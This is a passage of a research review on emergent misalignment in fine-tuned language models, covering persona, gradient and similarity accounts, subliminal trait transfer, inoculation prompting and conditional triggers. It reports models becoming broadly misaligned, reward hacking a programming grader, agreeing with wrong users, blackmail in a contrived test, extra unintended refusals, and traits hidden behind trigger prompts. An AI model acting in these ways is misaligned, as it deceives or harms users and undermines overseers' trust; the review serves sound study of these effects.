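The trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversation. Refusals don't account for all of the benefit, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations counting only questions that both models answered. It also did at least as well as the standard model on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

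### Resistance to harmful fine-tuning

The researchers then fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had already been through beneficial-trait RL and one that had not been through RL. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Fall without RL | Fall after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
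| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models got worse at giving medical advice, as the training intended, but the damage outside medicine was much smaller in the model with beneficial-trait RL. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and point out that the comparison model had no RL at all, so the difference might come from any long RL run rather than from the beneficial traits. Repeating the test with the model that received standard RL would help separate the two explanations.

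The same team did compare against the standard RL model when they prompted models to adopt a harmful character. An instruction to give bad medical advice lowered the standard model's average health score by 0.251 and the beneficial model's by 0.119. An instruction to be a careful medical adviser helped both about equally. This is better evidence that the traits themselves add some resistance, but it comes from prompting, which doesn't change the weights.

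### How precisely a developer can aim

Fine-tuning produced the intended behaviour in both projects. Betley and colleagues' model wrote insecure code, and OpenAI's scored higher on the chosen traits. Developers also have real control over the direction of the wider effects. Training on the same insecure code did not harm the model's general behaviour when the user had asked for such code, and training on the same conversations brought no general benefit when the reward did not depend on the traits.

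Developers have much less control over how far the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond its target. In the model without RL, training on bad medical advice lowered the two health scores by an average of 0.33 and the three other scores by an average of 0.36. The damage outside the target was about as large as the damage to it, although this comparison is rough because the scales differ. In the model with beneficial-trait RL, the same training lowered the scores by averages of 0.26 and 0.10. How far the effects spread therefore depends on the model's earlier training as well as on the fine-tuning examples.

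The two projects don't show that good and bad behaviour spread equally easily. Betley and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on only flawed answers, and cite later work in which the effect needed at least 75% insecure code. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, and 5% of the data was enough. The models and tests also differed, and many of OpenAI's evaluations are internal, so outsiders can't repeat the full comparison.

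Wide effects are useful when the developer wants them, since nobody can write examples for every situation a model will meet. But even the beneficial training caused extra refusals in everyday conversation, which the team had not intended. Harmless instruction data can weaken refusals, so reading the training data isn't enough to predict its effects. The result can also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data with three random seeds, the share of harmful requests it complied with typically differed by 5 percentage points between runs, and in one case by 26. A developer who repeats a training procedure that produced a safe model still has to test the new one.

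## Why training on one task changes behaviour on others

After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, it gave harmful answers about marriage and world domination, although the examples contained nothing about either subject. Something inside the model must link the training task to these subjects, and researchers disagree about what it is.

The persona account holds that a model learns during pretraining to write like different types of speaker, called personas, because it has to predict text by many kinds of people and fictional characters. Harmful example answers fit a reckless or malicious speaker better than a careful one, so fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to write as that speaker on every subject. In February 2026, Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, proposed a general version called the persona selection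 model. In their view, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters a model learned in pretraining.

According to the gradient account, a training step that makes insecure code more likely also changes other answers because the same weights serve many tasks, and some of those changes happen to be harmful. This explanation does not require the model to represent a speaker. The similarity account treats the effect as ordinary generalization, which should be strongest on prompts that the model represents much as it represents the training prompts.

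### What each account predicts

The persona account has a simple mathematical version. Suppose the model mixes the predictions of several speakers, where speaker k has weight π_k and gives answer y the probability p_k:

p(y | x) = Σ_k π_k p_k(y | x)

If a softmax over scores s_k sets the weights, the gradient of the loss for each score is

∂loss/∂s_k = π_k − π_k p_k(y | x) / p(y | x)

By Bayes' rule, the last term is the probability that speaker k wrote the example. A training step therefore raises the score of any speaker that the example makes more probable.

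Suppose a model gives a careful programmer a weight of 0.99 and a reckless one a weight of 0.01. When a user makes an ordinary request, the careful programmer writes insecure code 2% of the time and the reckless one 80% of the time. If the answer is insecure, the probability that the reckless programmer wrote it rises from 1% to 29%, so a training step on that answer increases the reckless programmer's weight. If the user had asked for insecure code and both programmers would supply it 80% of the time, the gradient on the weights would be zero.

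The loss could also fall if the careful speaker learned to write insecure code without changing on other subjects. The persona account therefore holds only if changing the mixture is easier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found general misalignment easier to learn than misalignment on one subject. They also trained a model on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules, and under none of them did the model learn the task equally well with clearly less harm elsewhere.

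The gradient and similarity accounts are closely related. In the earlier formula for how a training step on one prompt affects another, the factor K depends on how the two prompts use the weights. For the output layer, K is h(x) · h(x′), where h is the internal state that the layer receives. If all states have the same length, the logits for a prompt with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the training prompt change nine times as much as those for one with a similarity of 0.1. In earlier layers, the effect also depends on the gradients that reach them, so the similarity between states is only a rough guide to its size.

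| | Persona account | Gradient account | Similarity account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that should change most | Those a bad speaker would answer differently | Those whose gradients resemble the training examples' | Those whose internal states resemble the training prompts' |
| Blocking the features of a bad speaker | Prevents the spread | Leaves other routes open | No clear prediction |
| Same data, differently trained model | Similar effect, if it learned similar speakers | Often a different effect | Similar effect, if it represents the prompts similarly |

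### Features of a bad character

The persona account predicts that a fine-tuned model will contain traces of a bad character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such traces (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not.

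The team then compared the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features that they had trained on pretraining text. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the internal states while the model runs. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Several of the other features with strong effects respond to sarcasm.

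Wang and colleagues also found this effect with reinforcement learning. When they rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, it became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries much less information than an example answer, so they suggest that training drew on something the model already represented.

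The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The copy trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the copy trained on secure code, so the broad misalignment and the tendency to write insecure code are at least partly separate.

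A single evil character doesn't explain all of this. Different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Steering with the toxic persona feature, for example, increased suggestions of illegal acts but not factual errors.

Losing refusals can't be the main cause of broad misalignment, although the 2025 post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposed that fine-tuning only removes restraints. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It was misaligned in a few narrow areas beforehand, but fine-tuning on wrong advice made it broadly misaligned, about as much as it did the ordinary version. The results for base models support the same conclusion.

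The most striking evidence for personas comes from training examples that are individually harmless. In a mid-2026 interview with Qureshi for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, described a model trained on Adolf Hitler's tastes, such as his favourite soup or composer. After training, the model began to identify as Hitler. It is hard to see what could have caused this except the combination of answers, which points to one person.

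### Removing the persona during training

Steering shows that a feature can produce bad behaviour, but fine-tuning might produce it through a different mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this by removing persona information during training.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the differences in the model's internal states had to come from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarized these differences as a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional internal state. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

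During fine-tuning on harmful advice, Nadaf then removed the part of each internal state h that lay in the persona subspace:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.

| Treatment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Same, with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same, with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
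| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0% to 45.4% |

This is the best evidence so far that information about the speaker helps cause the spread. However, the removal also eliminated the trained behaviour, and the score for following the narrow lesson fell from 0.902 to zero. The model may have lost the ability to portray a reckless adviser, in which case the experiment doesn't separate the broad effect from the narrow one. Harmless fine-tuning still worked under the same removal, but this doesn't settle the question, because Nadaf's measure of the narrow lesson came from the same alignment scores as the main result.

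The experiment also covers only one model. Nadaf cites a study that tried a similar removal on two other sizes of Qwen and also found less misalignment. But that study found that pushing a model away from the persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. In Nadaf's model, removing the subspace after fine-tuning prevented only 36% of the misalignment, so by then other mechanisms may have caused the rest.

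Some of Nadaf's other measurements fit the gradient account better. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers more likely relative to aligned ones. A step on the same code with an educational purpose had a smaller effect, as the persona account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two had in common. Adjusted for step size, ordinary chat data pushed the model in this direction more than insecure code did, which means much of the early movement did not depend on the training data suggesting a bad speaker.

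Nadaf also tested what happens when a fixed amount of bad data covers more subjects, and the results give the persona account little support. On that account, flaws in four subjects are better evidence of a bad speaker than flaws in one. Training on four subjects together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than merging four separately trained adapters did. But a harmless four-subject mixture raised it by 115, compared with 128 for the bad mixture, and the advantage over merging reversed when Nadaf also counted changes in the aligned answers.

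### Predicting which prompts will change

If a model simply switched to a bad persona, the resemblance between a question and the training data shouldn't matter much. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that it matters a lot. They collected 822 real user prompts that a malicious assistant could answer harmfully, and recorded the model's internal state at the end of each prompt before fine-tuning. They then measured how far each state was from the average state for the training prompts:

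distance = 1 − cosine similarity

After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

The figure overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest. In three of the four training sets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where they found no strong link between it and closeness.

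Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to predict how harmful a language model's answers to each question would be after fine-tuning. Its inputs were 150 numbers per question that summarized the language model's internal states before fine-tuning. It explained 20 to 50% of the variation in harmfulness between questions. States from the base model worked as well as states from the post-trained one, so much of the relevant structure was probably there by the end of pretraining. The unexplained variation must come from the fine-tuning data, chance and whatever their method missed.

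They also found that fine-tuning moved the internal states for training and test prompts in similar directions. The more a test prompt's state resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly it moved, as the similarity account predicts. This relation was much weaker in the last layer than in the middle of the network.

The format of the training data also affects misalignment. When Li and colleagues changed only the format, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Format also affected the internal direction associated with misalignment. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing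 the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. They compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones, but the results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the two correlations were almost the same, at −0.65 and −0.66.

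These results are good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't switch the model completely to one evil persona. They don't rule out a weaker version, in which fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write as a bad speaker, with the largest increase on prompts like the training data. An instruction to be evil applies to everything that follows it, so its effect needn't vary with the prompt in the same way.

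Similarity also has limits as a predictor. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight original questions. This left the questions' meaning almost unchanged but often altered how harmful the answers were. Distance barely predicted these changes. A direction fitted to the harm scores of the 822 prompts predicted them better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, so similarity along particular directions seems to matter more than overall closeness.

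### Traits that spread through unrelated data

In some experiments, the training data seems to contain no information about a speaker. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes one example, called subliminal learning. Researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of a certain animal, and had it write number sequences. They filtered out any explicit reference to the trait, then used the remaining sequences to train a "student" that started from the same model as the teacher. The student acquired the trait, and the same method also passed on misalignment.

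Scientific American reported that the trait passed from teacher to student only when the two networks were very similar, such as separately fine-tuned versions of one base model. If the numbers had contained a description of a speaker that any reader could recognize, a different model should have learned the trait too. The gradient account explains the restriction. When two networks have nearly the same weights, training the student to match the teacher on number sequences also moves it towards the teacher on other questions.

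In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers, without a teacher. They used gradients to estimate how much each number would push the model towards naming a chosen favourite animal. Leaving selected numbers out of the loss changed which animal the model named. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between runs of the same training recipe. Random numbers have no author whose traits a model could infer, so the obvious explanation is that the effect is a by-product of shared weights. The results are preliminary, and a change of favourite animal is much smaller than broad misalignment.

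### A test with human-written text

If bad personas come from pretraining text, fine-tuning on that kind of text might bring them out. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They first found features that caused misalignment when steered. Steering one of these features in a Gemma model with 27 billion weights produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning.

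Next, they searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. The documents included descriptions of villains, accounts of coercive control and sarcastic opinion pieces. The models' pretraining data isn't public, so they took the sample from an open collection of similar material.

The team turned the documents into training examples by having a language model write a matching prompt for each one. In one version, the answer was the human-written document with only web clutter removed. In another, a language model wrote a new question and answer based on the document. The table gives the highest misalignment rates for the larger Gemma model after training on 1,000 examples chosen for its own strongest feature.

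| Answers in the training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| New questions and answers based on them | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The generated pairs reliably caused misalignment in both Gemma models, while the human-written documents did not reliably do so in any of the three models tested. Pairs based on random documents had a weaker effect than pairs based on the selected ones, so the subject matter contributed. But the subject matter and the activated feature were not enough to cause misalignment, since fine-tuning on the raw documents raised the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases without making the models coherently misaligned.

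Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning has to attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. A blog post about a villain shows the model little about how an assistant would behave, even when the post appears as an assistant's answer. The similarity account can also explain the result, because generated questions and answers look more like the test conversations than web pages do. Since both versions had prompts, the difference could also come from the wording that language models tend to use.

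Results from Zhang and colleagues make that last explanation less likely. The researchers took human-written answers to chemistry questions on Stack Exchange and made one training set from the highest-rated answers and another from the lowest-rated. Both sets caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated answers caused more. Human-written text can therefore have this effect, at least when it answers a question. The persona account explains why worse answers did more harm, but not why the best answers did any. For the best answers, a general side effect of training seems more plausible, perhaps along with some loss of earlier safety training.

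### Where the accounts are compatible

The accounts partly describe the same process at different levels. Every change in fine-tuning comes from gradients, including any change in how strongly the model favours a persona. Similarity between prompts can determine where that change has the most effect. A model could therefore learn a bad persona and show it mainly on prompts that resemble its fine-tuning data.

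Researchers still disagree about how much of the spread depends on features of a speaker. Nadaf's removal experiment suggests that a large share does in one model, and the Hitler example is hard to explain without them. Subliminal learning shows that traits can also spread without any recognizable speaker. This share probably varies with the training data, and the spread from coherent harmful advice may depend on personas much more than the spread from random numbers does.

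Even within the persona account, it is unclear what changes in the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift towards harmful characters from a loss of the ability to keep characters apart. It proposes a test in which the model undergoes harmful fine-tuning while also being trained to preserve its answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, a shift towards harmful characters would be enough to explain the effect.

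We also can't be as sure as the account's name implies that the personas come from pretraining, because Nadaf extracted the subspace from a post-trained model. Repeating the extraction on its base model would help settle the question.

Models with unusual pretraining data could further narrow down the cause. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained only on English text written before 1931. If fine-tuning Talkie on harmful medical advice made it broadly misaligned, the effect could not require modern stories about rogue AI or the habits of internet trolls, although villains in older fiction could still contribute. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection also includes a comparison model with the same design and amount of training computation. The base version of Talkie would be a better test than the chat version, because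 the developers used a language model as a judge when training the chat version, and that judge may have passed on modern ideas about how an assistant behaves.

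## Why the same examples can teach different lessons

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on mathematics problems in which the user always proposes the correct answer. In every example, the assistant confirms the answer and then works through the solution. At least two rules fit this data. The model could check the user's answer and confirm it if it is correct, or it could confirm whatever the user proposes. The rules differ only when the user is wrong, which never happens in the examples, so both give the same training loss.

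Researchers call this underdetermination, because the data doesn't determine which rule the model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a Gemma model with 2 billion weights on problems of this kind, and it learned to agree with users who were wrong. Agreeing with the user and checking the arithmetic both fit the examples, so the model and the training procedure must have determined which rule it learned. Agreeing is probably easier for a small model than checking arithmetic. A model that was better at arithmetic might learn to check the answers from the same data.

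Commercial models make mistakes that seem to come from training examples that fit more than one lesson. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, said this was incorrect and that the answer was 13. Developers assemble post-training data from separate sets of examples, each meant to teach a behaviour such as correcting users' mistakes. Murray and colleagues point out that these sets rarely show where the behaviour should stop. A model can then learn to correct people whenever a question has a certain form.

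### Changing the instructions around an example

Developers can influence which rule a model learns without changing the answers in the data. In *Inoculation Prompting* (another paper has the same main title), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model then used both in general conversation. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the resulting model almost never used Spanish when tested without the instruction, though it often still wrote in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, the model often used Spanish but almost never wrote in capitals. The team calls such an instruction an inoculation prompt.

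The size of the prediction error can explain this result. If the instruction raises the model's chance of choosing Spanish from 0.1% to 95%, the error on the choice of language falls from 0.999 to 0.05, so the push towards Spanish is about twenty times smaller. Capitals are as improbable as before, so the model still has to learn them.

Wichers and colleagues found evidence for this explanation. The more strongly an instruction brought out a behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation prompt, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the instructions at all, yet some of them still worked. Unrelated instructions did much less, so changing the prompt between training and testing can't explain the whole effect. Changing one word can also make a prompt much less effective, as happened when the researchers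 replaced "Behave" with "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct".

Inoculation also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant, and then tested it without that instruction. The model still learned to write insecure code but showed very little broad misalignment.

The unwanted behaviour can remain in an inoculated model and return when the prompt includes the instruction used in training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training data about Hitler's tastes. They asked the models their name, in the answer format of the training examples. Models trained without inoculation identified as Hitler 31% of the time, while seven of the ten inoculated models did so at most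 1% of the time. With the instruction back in the prompt, the inoculated models did so close to 100% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back in many cases, though the results varied widely between training runs. In models trained with a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very similar to that prompt did so.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which users ask for insecure code to teach a class. GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question also mentioned preparing materials for a class. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts most likely to bring back a suppressed behaviour are those that put the model in an internal state closest to the one the inoculation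 prompt produces. Inoculation therefore seems to limit where a behaviour appears more than it prevents the model from learning it.

### How far a behaviour spreads from its training context

Developers often train a model with a fixed instruction, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the trained behaviour sometimes spreads to conversations without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context, and more local personas that particular instructions bring out. In their account, training in a context close to the default persona changes that persona, so the new behaviour spreads widely, while training in a more distant context mainly changes a local one.

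To test this, they trained two models on four behaviours, including agreeing with wrong users and mentioning goblins, under 15 different instructions. For each of the 120 resulting models, they measured

narrowness = rate under the training instruction − average rate under other instructions

Before training, they also measured how far each instruction moved the model's internal states from their default. Greater distance correlated with greater narrowness, at an average of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

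A correlation could have other causes, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They took one instruction, which described a playful mentor, and trained the model to continue ordinary web text under it as it would under its default prompt. Then they taught the model the new behaviours. The table gives narrowness in percentage points, and a lower figure means the behaviour spread further.

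| Preparation before teaching the behaviour | Distance from default | Goblins | Agreeing with wrong users | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor matched to the default persona | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to another character | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Two unrelated characters matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the mentor close to the default persona made all three behaviours spread further. Matching two unrelated characters hardly changed the distance but still lowered one score by 9 points, so part of that drop may come from the extra training itself. The effect on goblins was also modest. Distance therefore helps predict which contexts will limit a behaviour's spread better than others, but it doesn't reliably predict how far any one behaviour will spread.

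The account suggests that adding a KL penalty only under the default prompt could contain a behaviour. In Qwen3-4B, this reduced goblin mentions under other instructions from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training instruction rose slightly. Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty in RL on programming problems with a grader that the model could trick. The table shows results under the ordinary training instruction, although the inoculated model had trained with a request to cheat instead.

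| Training | Correct solutions | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary RL | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| RL with an inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| RL with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| RL with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The new penalty stopped almost all the cheating and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Inoculation did better under the default prompt, where it lowered cheating from 41.8% to 23.3%, but the result varied greatly between runs. The experiment tested one inoculation prompt on one small model, so it is weak evidence about inoculation in RL generally.

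### How a trait passes through unrelated data

The model that writes the training answers can also affect what another model learns from them. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model picks up its teacher's trait from number sequences the teacher wrote. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and published it again in 2026.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They told a Qwen model with 7 billion weights that it loved a certain animal, such as the wolf, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They filtered out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal. Finally, they asked this copy 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times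 each.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After LoRA training at rank 32, the student mentioned them in 50.4%. When the training and test prompts both introduced the model as ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9% at rank 8.

But the effect is fragile. With Qwen's usual prompt, the figure was 1.0% at rank 2 and 22.0% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also weakened or disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that the effect is usually absent under full fine-tuning, but that LoRA or a penalty on changes to the model can produce it. The paper suggests that such restrictions favour simple solutions, which may reproduce the trait as well as the numbers. However, LoRA is very common, and Cloud and colleagues also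 found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method isn't public. Calling the effect an "artifact" therefore shouldn't imply that it occurs only in unusual conditions.

A model with two weights shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0). A request for numbers is the input (1, 1), and a question about animals is (1, 0). Training the teacher to have a trait moves its weights to (1, 0), so it outputs 1 for both inputs. The student then trains only on the teacher's answer to the request for numbers. Its two weights receive the same gradient and rise to (0.5, 0.5), where it matches the teacher on numbers. Its output on the animal question also rises from 0 to 0.5.

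The same argument works for larger networks if the difference between teacher and student is small. Let the student start at θ₀ and the teacher be at θ₀ + Δ. Their outputs on the training prompts then differ by about JΔ, where J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. A gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of that step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

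Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A small enough step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompts are about. This makes some transfer likely, though it doesn't guarantee that every answer moves closer to the teacher's. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs mostly reflects other differences between the networks. In the small example, another network might represent the animal question as (1, −1), and the same training on numbers would then leave its answer at 0.

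Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied this in small networks that recognize handwritten digits. A student trained only on a teacher's outputs for random noise could learn to recognize digits if both networks had started with the same weights. Because the two networks shared an output layer, training changed the student's first layer until its internal states lined up with the teacher's. When the researchers kept the first layer fixed, the transfer failed.

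Traits can also pass between unrelated models when the training answers are ordinary text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the other to risk harming people to reach a business goal. Both versions answered the same science and knowledge questions, and Tang and Yen trained a separate copy of Granite-4.1-8B, a model from a different family, on each version's correct answers. The student of the more cautious teacher avoided the harmful choice in 51.5% of test scenarios, compared with 28.1% for the other student. When the teachers were based on a Mistral model instead, the two Granite students differed little. Written explanations can carry more of a teacher's habits than lists of numbers can, which may be why the teacher and student didn't need to start from the same model.

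### How other examples change the lesson

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding harmless examples to a dataset can strengthen the effect of flawed ones. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for users called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

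Longer training doesn't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 lists for as many steps as the mixture needed produced no German, and using twenty times as many lists from the German teacher produced at most 4.0%. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of them came from the German teacher, and it was zero when all or none of them did.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model in which an output of 1 stands for the German teacher's trait. Suppose a request for numbers contributes a feature of size 3 and the name Michael a feature of size 1. Every list from the German teacher has both, so the student must satisfy

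3w_task + w_name = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy 3w_task + w_name = 1. A penalty on the sum of their squares selects w_task = 0.3 and w_name = 0.1, because a larger feature can produce the same output with a smaller weight. An ordinary question from Michael contains the name but not the number task, so the output is only 0.1. The clean lists contain the task without the name, which adds the condition 3w_task = 0. Then w_name must be 1, and the trait appears in full whenever Michael asks a question.

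With a penalty and limited data, their formula for the share of the trait that appears is

L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

Here n_p is the number of lists from the German teacher and n_c is the number of clean ones. q is 1 if the clean requests match the others and 0 if they are unrelated. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

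| Lists from the German teacher | Clean lists | L | Measured rate of German answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% | At most 4.0% |
| 9,000 | 21,000 | 81% | 58.7% |

The constants are illustrative, so the table shows that the formula has the right general form, but not that it predicts exact rates. The formula correctly implies that the clean data must provide a contrast. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instruction data, and also when they removed the names. But the formula can't explain why a Gemma model learned the trait from 50,000 or more of the German teacher's lists without any clean data.

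The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on outdated bird names in answers to Michael, and it sometimes wrote like a person from the 19th century when Michael asked about other things. Adding modern bird names in answers to other users raised the rate of these 19th-century answers from 8.1% to 71.9%. Similarly, when reward-hacking examples carried an inoculation prompt, mixing in clean examples with a normal prompt raised misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, while the rate under the normal prompt stayed close to that of the untrained model. A developer who adds inoculation prompts only to flawed examples could therefore create this contrast by accident.

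Clean data can also hide a behaviour that the flawed examples alone would have taught. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. But when asked to answer in a Python format, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In both studies, the clean examples helped the model connect the behaviour with a narrower context.

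### Why removing examples can fail

Developers often try to prevent an unwanted trait by deleting the examples most likely to cause it. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that this often works poorly. They studied several traits of Gemini models, including tendencies to doubt that the year is 2026 and to commit blackmail in a contrived test.

The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data. The resulting model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the team used the original answers, which came from other developers' models. The prompts were identical, so the traits must have depended on the answers. Subliminal learning through shared initial weights is an unlikely cause, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different ones.

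They next looked for the prompts responsible. For doubts about the date, they selected 734 prompts for which either set of answers mentioned a date. Deleting these prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect, but keeping them with the original answers removed the trait. The trait appeared when they used Gemini's answers for these prompts and the original answers for all the others. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

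Underdetermination may explain this. Deleting an example removes evidence for a behaviour without adding any against it. Gemini's other answers may contain mild traces of the trait or suggest a kind of assistant that would have it, and nothing in the remaining data contradicts this. Replacement answers show the model what to do instead. The team couldn't establish which features of the remaining answers carried the traits. Another trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, followed a different pattern. It became less common when the prompts changed, but depended little on which model had written the answers.

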